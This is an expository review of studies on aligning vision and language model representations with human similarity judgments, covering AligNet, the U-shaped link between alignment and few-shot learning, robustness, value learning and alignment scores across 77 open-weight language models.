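A different training objective might produce more human-like representations without using any human similarity judgments. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* by replacing ImageNet's 1,000 categories with a handful of very broad ones.

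To make the categories, the researchers found the direction along which CLIP's representations of the ImageNet photographs varied most, then split the photographs at the median into two groups. Splitting again along the second and third directions gave four groups and then eight. They then trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into these groups. The networks they compared had the same architecture, images and training settings, and differed only in their labels.

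A simple network trained on eight categories matched the THINGS similarities better than the same network trained on 1,000. It also beat every existing model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. Networks trained on about 10,000 photographs with broad labels beat the 1,000-category network trained on all of ImageNet. The advantage of broad labels also held for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer.

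The labels came from CLIP, so they could have carried some knowledge from human captions. But Mehta and Bonner also made eight categories by hand, using the distinctions between natural and artificial, small and large, and indoor and outdoor. These also scored higher on human similarity than the 1,000 categories, but slightly lower than the categories from CLIP.

This is strong evidence that accuracy and alignment can diverge, because a network that has learned eight groups has had no training in telling a beagle from a basset hound. It is weaker evidence that the network arranges similar things, such as dogs, wolves and foxes, as people would. The researchers used RSA over all pairs of objects, and a network can score well on that by separating animals, food and vehicles. They also found an improvement for 82% of individual concepts, but they compared each concept with all the others, most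 of which were from different groups.

### Why alignment might help with few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths asked what a model gains from alignment. They give the example of a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. The alchemist knows the same materials as the chemist but would learn little, because he would generalise incorrectly from the demonstration.

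Their theory treats this as communication between a teacher and a student. Both know the same $n$ objects, which vary along $d$ dimensions, but only the teacher can see a new one. The teacher describes it by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the truck?", and each answer is one bit of information. If the two represent the known objects identically, the student needs on the order of $d\log n$ answers to work out where the new object belongs.

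Now suppose that they disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons. An answer that is true for the teacher is then false for the student with probability $\varepsilon$, as if the message had passed through a noisy telephone line that sometimes turns a yes into a no. Information theory gives the amount of useful information that each answer can carry, called the capacity of the channel:

$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

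The number of answers needed is then on the order of $d\log n / C(\varepsilon)$. With 10% disagreement, the capacity $C(\varepsilon)$ is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with no disagreement. With 30%, it needs about 8.4 times as many. With 50%, the answers carry no information, so no number of them is enough.

With 90% disagreement, the student again needs only 1.9 times as many, because it can reverse the answers, which makes most of them right. Earlier work had shown that category labels can be translated into comparisons of this kind, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted the same pattern for few-shot learning. Performance plotted against alignment should form a U, with moderately aligned learners doing worst.

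### The U shape in 491 networks

They tested the prediction on 491 networks trained on ImageNet. They measured alignment by comparing each network's similarities with more than 425,000 similarity judgments that about 1,200 people made on six sets of pictures. To measure few-shot learning, they trained a small classifier on each network's representation, using between one and 80 labelled examples of every CIFAR-100 category.

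The most aligned networks learned best from few examples, but the least aligned ones did better than those with near-average alignment. The same pattern appeared on three difficult variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that most networks get wrong, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks at each level of alignment.

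| Test | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but they come from groups of only five networks, which may also differ in general quality. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also analyzed all 491 networks, controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy and measuring how far each network's alignment was from the average in either direction. This distance correlated with accuracy on the three difficult tests at only 0.15 to 0.24. The effect was stronger for learning from a single example, where alignment predicted about 20% of the variance. It was weaker for pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

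If the relationship between alignment and performance is U-shaped, more alignment is not always better. Raising a poorly aligned network to the average might make it worse, and the benefit would appear only well past the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that when high alignment is impractical, avoiding alignment may give better results. A U shape could also explain why earlier studies disagreed, since alignment would appear to hurt in a study that mostly sampled networks from the left side of the U and to help in one that mostly sampled the right.

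But the evidence for the left side of the U fits the theory less well than it appears to. The lowest point in the theory is at 50% agreement, and a student benefits from low alignment only if it disagrees with the teacher on most comparisons. In the experiment, the lowest point is near the average network's alignment. A trained network that places dogs near wolves probably agrees with people on well over half of all comparisons, even if it is one of the least aligned. If so, the theory predicts it will be among the worst learners.

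A few families of similar networks could also produce the U, even if changing the alignment of any one network had a different effect. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that every BEiT model, a kind of vision transformer, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. Almost all MobileNets, small networks designed for phones, had low to medium alignment and learned poorly. The study compared finished networks, so it cannot show what happens to a single network as its alignment rises.

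Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment may be sufficient for these benefits but is not necessary. The claim that it is not necessary is well supported, because BEiT learned well without high alignment. But "sufficient" is too strong, because the correlation leaves about 80% of the variance unexplained.

In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned categories from examples chosen by simulated teachers, whose alignment with the students and error rates varied. Students generally did better with a more aligned teacher. A teacher with an alignment of 0.8 that made errors 40% of the time was about as useful as one with an alignment of 0.3 that made none. The ordering among highly aligned teachers was less clear, partly because people resisted some of the categories. Still, in this experiment a less accurate teacher could be as useful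 as a perfectly accurate one because it organised things more as its students did.

### Alignment and adversarial attacks

Natural adversarial examples, such as those in ImageNet-A, are unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. An adversarial attack changes an image in ways that people usually can't see, so a more human-like network might withstand it better.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this with 144 networks. They took the networks' scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare networks with brains and behaviour. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods, at three strengths that could change each pixel by at most a quarter, a half or one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The table shows how much of the variance in accuracy under attack each average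 score explained.

| Benchmarks averaged | Weakest attack | Middle attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural (match with brain recordings) | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural (match with people's responses) | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering (mainly accuracy on ordinary and altered images) | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Behavioural alignment explained at most about 6% of the variance in robustness, and none under the strongest attack. The engineering average explained more under the two weaker attacks, but it mostly measures accuracy. Average alignment was therefore a poor substitute for testing a network's robustness directly.

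Some individual benchmarks were much more informative. The best predictors of robustness to the strongest attack included the tendency to classify cue-conflict images by shape and similarity to how neurons in V2, an early visual area, respond to texture. Other benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness, including several based on fMRI and many of the behavioural ones. Averaging the two kinds hides the predictive value of each. This fits the earlier finding by Ahlert and colleagues that alignment measures are often inconsistent with each other.

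Comparing 105 benchmarks with three attacks gives 315 correlations, some of which would look notable by chance. The shape and texture results are more credible because they form a pattern, but training may explain them. Some of the 144 networks were adversarially trained, which helps a network withstand attacks and also reduces its reliance on texture. Shape bias could therefore correlate with robustness without causing it. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven networks with a first stage modelled on the primate visual system because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. They suspect that earlier reports overestimated the robustness of that design.

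### Learning human values

Alignment should matter most where the right answer depends on people. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied whether a system with human-like representations learns people's values faster and does less harm while it learns. In their example, a household robot that is told off for stealing candy should conclude that other kinds of theft are wrong too, without having to try them.

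The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. One group of 200 people rated how similar the actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people for each quality. The researchers also obtained similarities from 20 language models. They asked four GPT models to rate the similarity of the actions, and used the distances between embeddings for the other models. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

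Each set of similarities went to a simple learning program, or agent, which could not change them. The agent repeatedly chose one action from ten options and received a score close to people's average rating. It learned from 25 actions over 1,000 rounds, and then had to choose among the 25 it had never tried. To estimate the value of a new action, it combined the scores of familiar ones according to similarity:

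$$\hat y = K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y.$$

Here $y$ lists the scores received so far, $K$ contains the similarities among the familiar actions, and $K_*$ contains the similarities between familiar and new ones. Wynn and colleagues showed mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that errors in $K_*$ should do more damage than equal errors in $K$. If an agent wrongly represents a new action as similar to a good one, it will predict a good score for the new action too.

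The experiments matched this prediction. For morality, the correlation between alignment and the average score on new actions was 0.63. It was 0.77 when the researchers measured alignment only between familiar and new actions, and 0.50 when they measured it only among familiar ones. The correlation was also positive for most other qualities, ranging from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.61 for integrity. The exception was difficulty, at −0.24, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard.

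The evidence on safety during learning is more mixed. For morality, more aligned agents earned higher scores while learning, but they also chose slightly more actions rated below 50, the cutoff for a bad action. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were just under the cutoff, and that aligned agents took far fewer of the worst ones. In separate simulations with artificial scores, agents with badly distorted similarities did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately, without using similarities.

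In a control experiment, human-like representations helped agents more with learning a human value, morality, than with learning to choose longer descriptions. The researchers gave some agents similarities based only on the length of each description. When the goal was morality, these agents took about 594 bad actions in 1,000 rounds, compared with 38 for agents with human similarities. When the goal was to choose longer descriptions, the length-based agents learned better, though they did not do better on new actions.

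Wynn and colleagues also moved each language model's similarities gradually towards people's, and every model's performance improved. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between finished models, since the agent and the task stayed the same. But they did this by mixing in people's ratings of the same 50 actions, including the ones used in the final test. A developer would need a model that makes human-like comparisons between actions nobody has rated.

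The correlations are also less certain than their reported significance suggests. Many are too small to be highly significant with only 20 models, so the calculation must have treated repeated runs of the same model as independent data points. The study did not control for general ability either, and the most aligned model, GPT-4, was one of the most capable. All the ratings came from English speakers in the United States, and all the actions were adapted from examples about justice.

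When nine chat models played the game directly, seeing past actions and scores as text, their alignment correlated with their average score at only 0.1. Most took fewer than one immoral action on average, so alignment could make little difference. They had presumably learned ordinary moral judgments in training and did not need to infer them from the scores. A better test for them would use the preferences of a particular person or group, which they could not already know.

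## AligNet: training vision models on human similarity judgments

Most of the studies of few-shot learning and robustness compared finished models. AligNet is a training method for raising a model's alignment. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven vision models and compared each model before and after the training. This is a fairly direct test of whether raising alignment improves a model, provided that the improvement comes from the human judgments and not just from the extra training.

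### Broad categories and fine distinctions

The researchers argue that vision models capture fine distinctions better than broad ones. A typical model represents the similarities among dog breeds well, but it often misses what a dog and a fish have in common, because the two look different. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the models picked the cat.

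Ordinary training does little to make a network learn such relationships. The usual classification loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so mistaking a beagle for a truck produces the same loss as mistaking it for a basset hound, provided "beagle" gets the same probability in both cases.

### A teacher that imitates human judgments

The THINGS judgments cover only 1,854 images, so a large network fine-tuned directly on them soon overfits and loses skills it had before. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this with two models, the fine-tuned models' accuracy at learning ImageNet categories from one example fell below the original models' in almost every run. They therefore used the judgments to build a teacher, a model that could produce human-like judgments about any number of new images.

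The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. It represents each image as a vector $x$ of 1,152 numbers. The researchers kept the network fixed and learned a transformation $Wx + b$, as in the earlier work on linear transformations but with two changes.

The first change was to match people's uncertainty as well as their choices. A single choice doesn't show how close the decision was, so the researchers estimated this with VICE, the embedding fitted to the THINGS choices. VICE gives each object a range of plausible positions. The researchers drew 50 embeddings from these ranges and averaged their predictions to get the probability that people would judge each of the three possible pairs most similar.

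The second change was a penalty that protects the fine distinctions SigLIP already makes. With $p_s$ for the human probabilities on triple $s$ and $t_s$ for the teacher's, the transformation minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} D(p_s\,\|\,t_s) + \lambda\,\lVert W - \bar w I\rVert_F^2,$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a measure of how far the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs are from people's. $\bar w$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty pulls $W$ towards a uniform rescaling, which would leave every image with the same neighbours as before.

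The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The noise ceiling is 66.67%, so the teacher achieves about 85% of the possible improvement over chance.

### From the teacher to the students

The researchers next applied the teacher to the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet and grouped its transformed representations into 500 clusters of similar images. They used k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its images. Three images chosen at random would nearly always come from three different categories, so the researchers took two images from one cluster and one from another to make most triples contain a related pair. They stopped at ten million triples because using more did not help.

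For each triple, the teacher supplied a soft label, a probability for each of the three pairs. Together, the triples and their soft labels make up the AligNet dataset. The last step is distillation, which means training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another. The student's loss is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} D(t_s\,\|\,q_s) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta^{*}-\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

where $q_s$ are the student's probabilities, $B$ is the number of triples in a training batch, $\theta$ are the student's weights and $\theta^{*}$ are its weights before fine-tuning. The second term discourages the student from moving far from what it already knows.

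Suppose that for a dog, a fish and a boat, the teacher gives dog–fish a probability of 0.7, fish–boat 0.2 and dog–boat 0.1. A student that gives each pair a probability of one third has a divergence of 0.30 from the teacher. A student that gives dog–fish 0.98 and each of the others 0.01 has a divergence of 0.59, even though both it and the teacher favour dog–fish. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence as well as wrong choices.

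The seven students were all vision transformers, but their original training differed. Three sizes of ViT had learned from ImageNet labels, DINOv1 and DINOv2 from images without labels, CapPa from writing captions, and a smaller SigLIP from matching images with text.

### Results on the Levels dataset

To test the diagnosis, the researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Each triple shows objects from three different categories, three images from the same category, or two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triple. ImageNet contains many dog breeds and bird species, so the researchers first grouped its categories into 717 broader classes to keep these animals from dominating the set. The scores below are the share of triples on which a model chose the same image as most of the five people.

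| | Three different categories | One category | Two from one category, one from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 35.5–57.4% | 40.8–62.9% | 70.4–93.7% |
| AligNet models | 65.7–68.6% | 58.9–62.9% | 93.1–94.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| Human agreement | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

For broad distinctions, the main text reports that the original models scored between 36.1% and 57.4%, but the supplement lists the largest ViT at 35.5%. That model had the lowest score before AligNet training and the highest afterwards. All seven students finished within three points of one another, so AligNet removed nearly all the differences in score that their original training had produced.

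The original models did worst on broad distinctions, as the diagnosis predicts. But all except DINOv1 were also well below human agreement on finer distinctions between images from a single category. Most of them were good at telling whether two pictures belonged to the same category, which is close to what many were trained to do.

On broad distinctions, every AligNet model scored above human agreement. This is possible because human agreement is how often one person's choice matches the majority of the other four, while a model's score is how often its choice matches the majority of all five. If four people picked the boat and one picked the dog on every triple, human agreement would be 80%, and a model that always picked the boat would score 100%. The AligNet models are therefore better than a typical person at predicting what most people will choose. None of them exceeded the ceiling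 on THINGS, where the test compares models with individual choices, and the best reached 62.5%.

People take longer over difficult choices, so the researchers also compared response times with each model's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's three probabilities, which is highest when all three pairs are equally likely. For broad distinctions, the correlation between response time and uncertainty was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original models and between 0.48 and 0.51 for the AligNet models, although the supplement gives the AligNet figure as close to 0.4. The correlation was higher for the AligNet models even though they were not trained on response times. However, response time is a rough measure of doubt. Its correlation with disagreement among the five people was only 0.33 on the same type of triple.

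The two Gemini models received the three images with written instructions similar to those given to people. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that both "substantially underperform" the AligNet models, which is true for broad distinctions. On images from a single category, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than five of the seven AligNet models. Without any training on AligNet, it also scored 61.3% on broad distinctions, close to the level of human agreement. Google has since released much stronger models, which may well do better.

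### Effects on other tasks

To test whether AligNet training was useful beyond matching human similarity judgments, the researchers froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier on its representation. With one labelled image per category, the AligNet version was more accurate than the original in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets covered subjects such as birds, flowers, textures and scenes. Among the largest gains, DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

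The BREEDS benchmarks test how well a classifier recognises unfamiliar subtypes of a category, a form of distribution shift. It might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, for example, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds as dogs. AligNet improved every model type on all four benchmarks, and the models that started out worst gained most. A benefit seems most likely on this kind of task, because it rewards a model for grouping different kinds of dog together.

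On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that most networks get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points and by 5.6 on average. On the ImageNet variants with corrupted images and artistic renditions, accuracy rose slightly on average but fell slightly for the SigLIP models. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model. AligNet improved its results on most few-shot and BREEDS tests, but had little effect on the ImageNet variants or made its results worse.

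That pattern suggests that the benefit may shrink as the original models improve. But larger ViTs gained more than smaller ones. When the classifier had ten examples per category, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the smallest ViT, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest. The researchers suggest that a larger model can learn the broad structure more easily, but the larger ViTs also had more room to improve because they began with poorer alignment and lower BREEDS scores.

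### Human information or extra training?

AligNet passes on to its student models both information about human judgments and some of what SigLIP-So400m learned from millions of images and their text. A ViT trained only on ImageNet would probably benefit from such a teacher even if no human judgments were involved.

To separate the two, the researchers repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP-So400m as the teacher, without the transformation fitted to THINGS, and called this version UnAligNet. The table shows average agreement with people across the seven students, calculated from the individual scores in the supplement.

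| Test | Original models | Unaligned teacher | Aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% |
| Levels, three different categories | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Levels, one category | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Levels, two from one category and one from another | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% |

The unaligned teacher produced a little under half of the gain on broad distinctions and about two-thirds of the gain within a single category. Human judgments account for the rest. They mattered most for DINOv2, the best original model on broad distinctions. Training with the unaligned teacher lowered DINOv2's score on those distinctions from 57.4% to 49.4%, while training with the aligned teacher raised it from 57.4% to 68.6%.

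The human judgments contributed much less to learning from one example. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the gains there came largely from the teacher and the distillation method. Students of the aligned teacher still did better than students of the unaligned one in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about 55 expected if the human judgments made no difference. The combinations share models and datasets, so they are not independent tests, but the researchers' analysis, which treated models as repeated measurements, also found a significant difference. The human judgments therefore seem to provide a small but fairly consistent benefit, while the 32 of 40 figure reflects everything that AligNet changes.

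This comparison covers only one-shot learning, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement on BREEDS and ImageNet-A is due to the human judgments. They may have helped, since SigLIP-So400m itself improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks when the researchers fine-tuned it on AligNet. A transformed version of the same model had supplied the labels, so the human judgments were the main new information it received. However, its gains were the smallest of any model, and networks can sometimes improve just by learning from their own outputs.

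The choice of triples also matters. Students trained on random triples did consistently and substantially worse at one-shot learning than students trained on the clustered ones. Using ImageNet's categories instead of clusters worked equally well. With the same human information but worse triples, researchers could easily have concluded that alignment is of little use.

AligNet can't replace ordinary training. A ViT-B trained from scratch on AligNet nearly matched the other students on THINGS and came close on BREEDS, but it reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, compared with 56% for the SigLIP student of the same size. This fits the idea that models learn mainly broad structure from AligNet and need other training to learn the details.

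In a further experiment, the researchers chose 200 pairs of images from the same category for which the aligned and unaligned versions of ViT-B gave the most different similarity scores, and 49 people rated how similar the content of each pair was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned model's scores and −0.12 with the unaligned model's. The unaligned version seemed to separate pictures by features such as colour and style, for example when one photograph was in black and white. The researchers had told the raters to ignore such features, which favoured the aligned model. The result is still informative because the THINGS judgments used only one picture per concept and contained no comparisons within a category.

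### Predicting how people learn

A model can get better at a task without becoming more like people at it. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues tested whether representations can predict how people learn. In one task, 91 people saw 120 pictures from THINGS and had to give each one to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes in gifts. In the other, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to earn points. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to generalise from earlier feedback.

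For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a linear model on the network's representations of the pictures and the feedback a participant had seen so far. They then used its estimates to predict the participant's next choice. They scored the predictions with McFadden's $R^2$, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}},$$

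where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the predictions made the participant's actual choices.

All but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance, and CLIP models did best. Part of CLIP's advantage came from its training objective. Among networks trained on the same collection of about 15 million captioned images, those that learned to match images with captions predicted people's choices better than those trained with SimCLR, which ignores the captions.

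The researchers also tested three sets of networks that others had already made more human-like. The first used the neural harmonizer. The second, DreamSim, was fine-tuned on human similarity judgments of computer-generated pictures. The third, gLocal, was a forerunner of AligNet's teacher and used a linear transformation that was fitted to THINGS and preserves local structure. None of the three methods consistently improved the prediction of human choices, and DreamSim made it worse. However, the harmonized and gLocal networks became more accurate at the tasks themselves, on average.

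Networks that agreed more with people's odd-one-out choices also tended to predict human learning better, with a correlation of 0.54. But raising alignment with gLocal helped only some of the networks, even though the hidden rules came from an embedding of the same THINGS judgments. The correlation may therefore reflect other features of the better networks, such as their size and amount of training data, both of which also predicted human choices.

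The method of testing may explain part of gLocal's result, because the linear model learns how much weight to give each part of a representation and can partly compensate for the weights that gLocal changes. AligNet alters the whole network and could have a larger effect, but Demircan and colleagues did not test it. Their study gives reason not to assume that a model trained to match one kind of human judgment will become more human-like in general, but it doesn't contradict the gains in one-shot learning and robustness, which concern accuracy.

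### Which abilities gain and which lose

The effects of alignment training also depend on what kind of similarity people judged. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, used NIGHTS, the dataset of 20,000 triples of computer-generated images on which DreamSim was trained. The images in each triple show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects. People chose which of two images was more like the third, and the dataset includes only triples on which all six to ten raters agreed.

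The researchers fine-tuned models such as CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 by training a small number of added weights. For each triple, the loss was

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\big),$$

where $d_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distance in the model's representation between the reference and the picture people chose, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the other picture. The loss falls to 0 once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05. Unlike AligNet's loss, it uses no information about uncertainty.

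The human-aligned models were better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, at estimating depth in 27 of 36, and at segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) in 16 of 20. They were also better at finding useful examples to show a vision-language model before it classified a new picture, even for medical images. But they became worse at classifying natural photographs, while AligNet's models mostly improved at this.

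The difference makes sense given the human data. A model trained on NIGHTS learns that the number and position of objects matter, which helps with counting but not with recognizing a beagle. AligNet's judgments compare kinds of objects, which helps with categories. Sundaram and colleagues compared several sets of human judgments and found that NIGHTS gave the largest general improvement, more than low-level judgments about pixels or high-level judgments about meaning. Muttenthaler and Kornblith worked on both this study and AligNet, so the two are not fully independent.

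*Beginning with You* (2025) describes a different schedule, in which a network learns from the NIGHTS judgments before learning to match images with text. The gains were largest on benchmarks that contained the same kinds of objects as NIGHTS. By contrast, a small ViT's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9% when Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned it on brain recordings.

Another group applied a similar idea to video. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on people's judgments of social similarity raised the variance a video model explained in such judgments from 4.3% to 16.0%, against a noise ceiling of 21.3%. A control version that learned from a language model instead reached 12.3%, so, as with AligNet, a good teacher model could provide much of the gain without human judgments. The human-aligned models recognised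 actions as well as before, with no evidence of improvement.

Correct labels can be better training data than human answers, even for predicting what people will say. *HumanDec* (2026) trained models to sort difficult pictures into 16 categories, using either people's choices or the correct labels. On the main dataset, models trained on the correct labels generally predicted people's responses better overall, but models trained on people's choices were more often better at predicting the exact wrong answer when someone made a mistake. People are right often enough that the correct label is a good guess at their response, so training on their choices helps mainly with predicting their errors.

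AligNet is also limited by the judgments it imitates. Its teacher assigns each pair of images a fixed similarity, although people's judgments change with context. The teacher also learned from pooled choices, so it can't represent differences between people. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) instead adapts DreamSim to one person and uses it in a model of that person's brain activity. After this adaptation, 6.2% of image pairs went from disagreeing with the person's own similarity judgments to agreeing with them, while 3.5% went the other way. The net gain is small, and the method needs judgments from each person it models.

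## Seventy-seven language models: alignment compared with benchmark scores

Most of the vision studies compare alignment with accuracy on a single test, ImageNet. Researchers test language models on many benchmarks, so they can check which scores correlate with human-like representations. Studdiford and colleagues did this with 77 open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download), ranging from under 300 million to more than 27 billion parameters. Some are base models, trained only to continue text, and others are also instruction-tuned.

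### From 35,000 answers to one score

The researchers picked 128 THINGS concepts, such as baklava, badger, kilt and lawnmower. Every model answered 35,000 randomly drawn questions, about a tenth of the 341,376 possible triples, in the version of the odd-one-out task with a reference item. The models saw each question on its own.

An algorithm then placed the concepts as points in 30 dimensions so that their distances would predict the answers. It assumes that

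$$P(i \text{ is judged closer to } j \text{ than to } k) = f(D_{ik} - D_{ij}),$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between two points and $f$ is a rising curve with $f(0) = 1/2$. If a model's point for crow is much nearer to owl than to guitar, the model should almost always pick the owl. For the human side, the researchers took the published THINGS embedding and kept the 30 dimensions that hold over 95% of its variance. The alignment score is the Procrustes R² between the two embeddings.

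The human embedding came from a different fitting method, SPoSE. To check whether this mattered, the researchers applied both methods to human judgments of 77 concepts and got nearly identical embeddings, with an R² of 0.99. Both embeddings came from the same people's judgments, so this figure is not a noise ceiling.

The paper's formula for the minimum number of judgments seems to contain a misprint. The formula is $n\,d\,(\log_2 n)^2$ for $n$ concepts in $d$ dimensions, and the paper gives the result as 26,900. Without the square, the formula gives 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880, which rounds to that figure. With the square, it gives 188,160, more than five times what the researchers collected. The theory in the appendix has a single logarithm, so the square is probably the mistake. The appendix also gives a different minimum, 31,288, which requires 29 dimensions, a multiplier of 4 and a base-10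 logarithm.

Such formulas are only a rough guide, because the theory does not specify the multiplier. A check with more data gives a better reason to trust 35,000 answers. The researchers collected 1.2 million judgments for two models, covering all 1,854 concepts. Alignment did not change significantly for Qwen2.5 14B, the best-scoring model, and changed only slightly for a very small Gemma model.

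### Instruction tuning, width and size

Alignment scores ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J, an early open model with six billion parameters, to 0.492 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B. Studdiford and colleagues first related alignment to each model property separately. They then combined all the properties in one regression that also accounted for differences between model families. This regression explained 78% of the variance in alignment.

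| Property | On its own | In the combined regression |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | higher alignment | 0.13 |
| Width of the feed-forward blocks | r = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Width of the hidden layers | r = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Context length (how much text a model can take in) | r = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training that included images | no effect | −0.102 |
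| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | not significant |
| Number of layers | r = 0.41 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | not significant |

Most of these results held when the researchers repeated the study with 213 words for emotions. In the combined regression, the size of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another) had no significant effect, and having more heads predicted lower alignment, so the regression doesn't support the abstract, which also lists larger heads among the strongest predictors.

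The result for parameters does not show that size is unimportant, because a transformer's parameter count depends mostly on its width and number of layers, and a regression that holds both constant leaves little for size to explain. The researchers checked that their significant predictors don't overlap too much, but parameter count is not one of those predictors.

Some of the widths listed in the appendix may also be wrong. The entry for "GPT-OSS-20B", the name of a 2025 OpenAI model, cites the 2022 paper on a different model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and gives what appear to be that model's specifications. The entry's very low score of 0.087 is therefore poor evidence about either model. The appendix gives the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 the same width as the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which seems unlikely. If the regression used these figures, its estimates for width are less reliable than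 they look.

Instruction tuning has much clearer support, because the full ranking includes many models both with and without it.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

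Instruction tuning roughly tripled the scores of the three larger Gemma 3 models, while going from 4 to 27 billion parameters made almost no difference. But part of what instruction tuning improves seems to be a model's ability to take the test. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored far below that of Qwen2.5 14B, but their tuned versions scored similarly. The smaller base model probably already had much of its knowledge about mangoes and guitars but answered erratically, which produces a poor embedding. Instruction tuning uses far less text than the original training, so it is unlikely to have taught the model most of what it knows about these objects.

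Scores from successive stages of training fit this explanation. OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.299 to 0.392 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. It then gained little from learning which of two answers people prefer (0.406) or from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (0.414). The 7B version showed the same pattern until the last stage, when it fell from 0.357 to 0.241. The paper's full ranking gives a score of 0.358 to Tülu 3, a model that had already been through all these stages. Its figures for Llama 3.1 8B seem to treat that as the score before supervised fine-tuning, which makes alignment appear to fall to 0.301.

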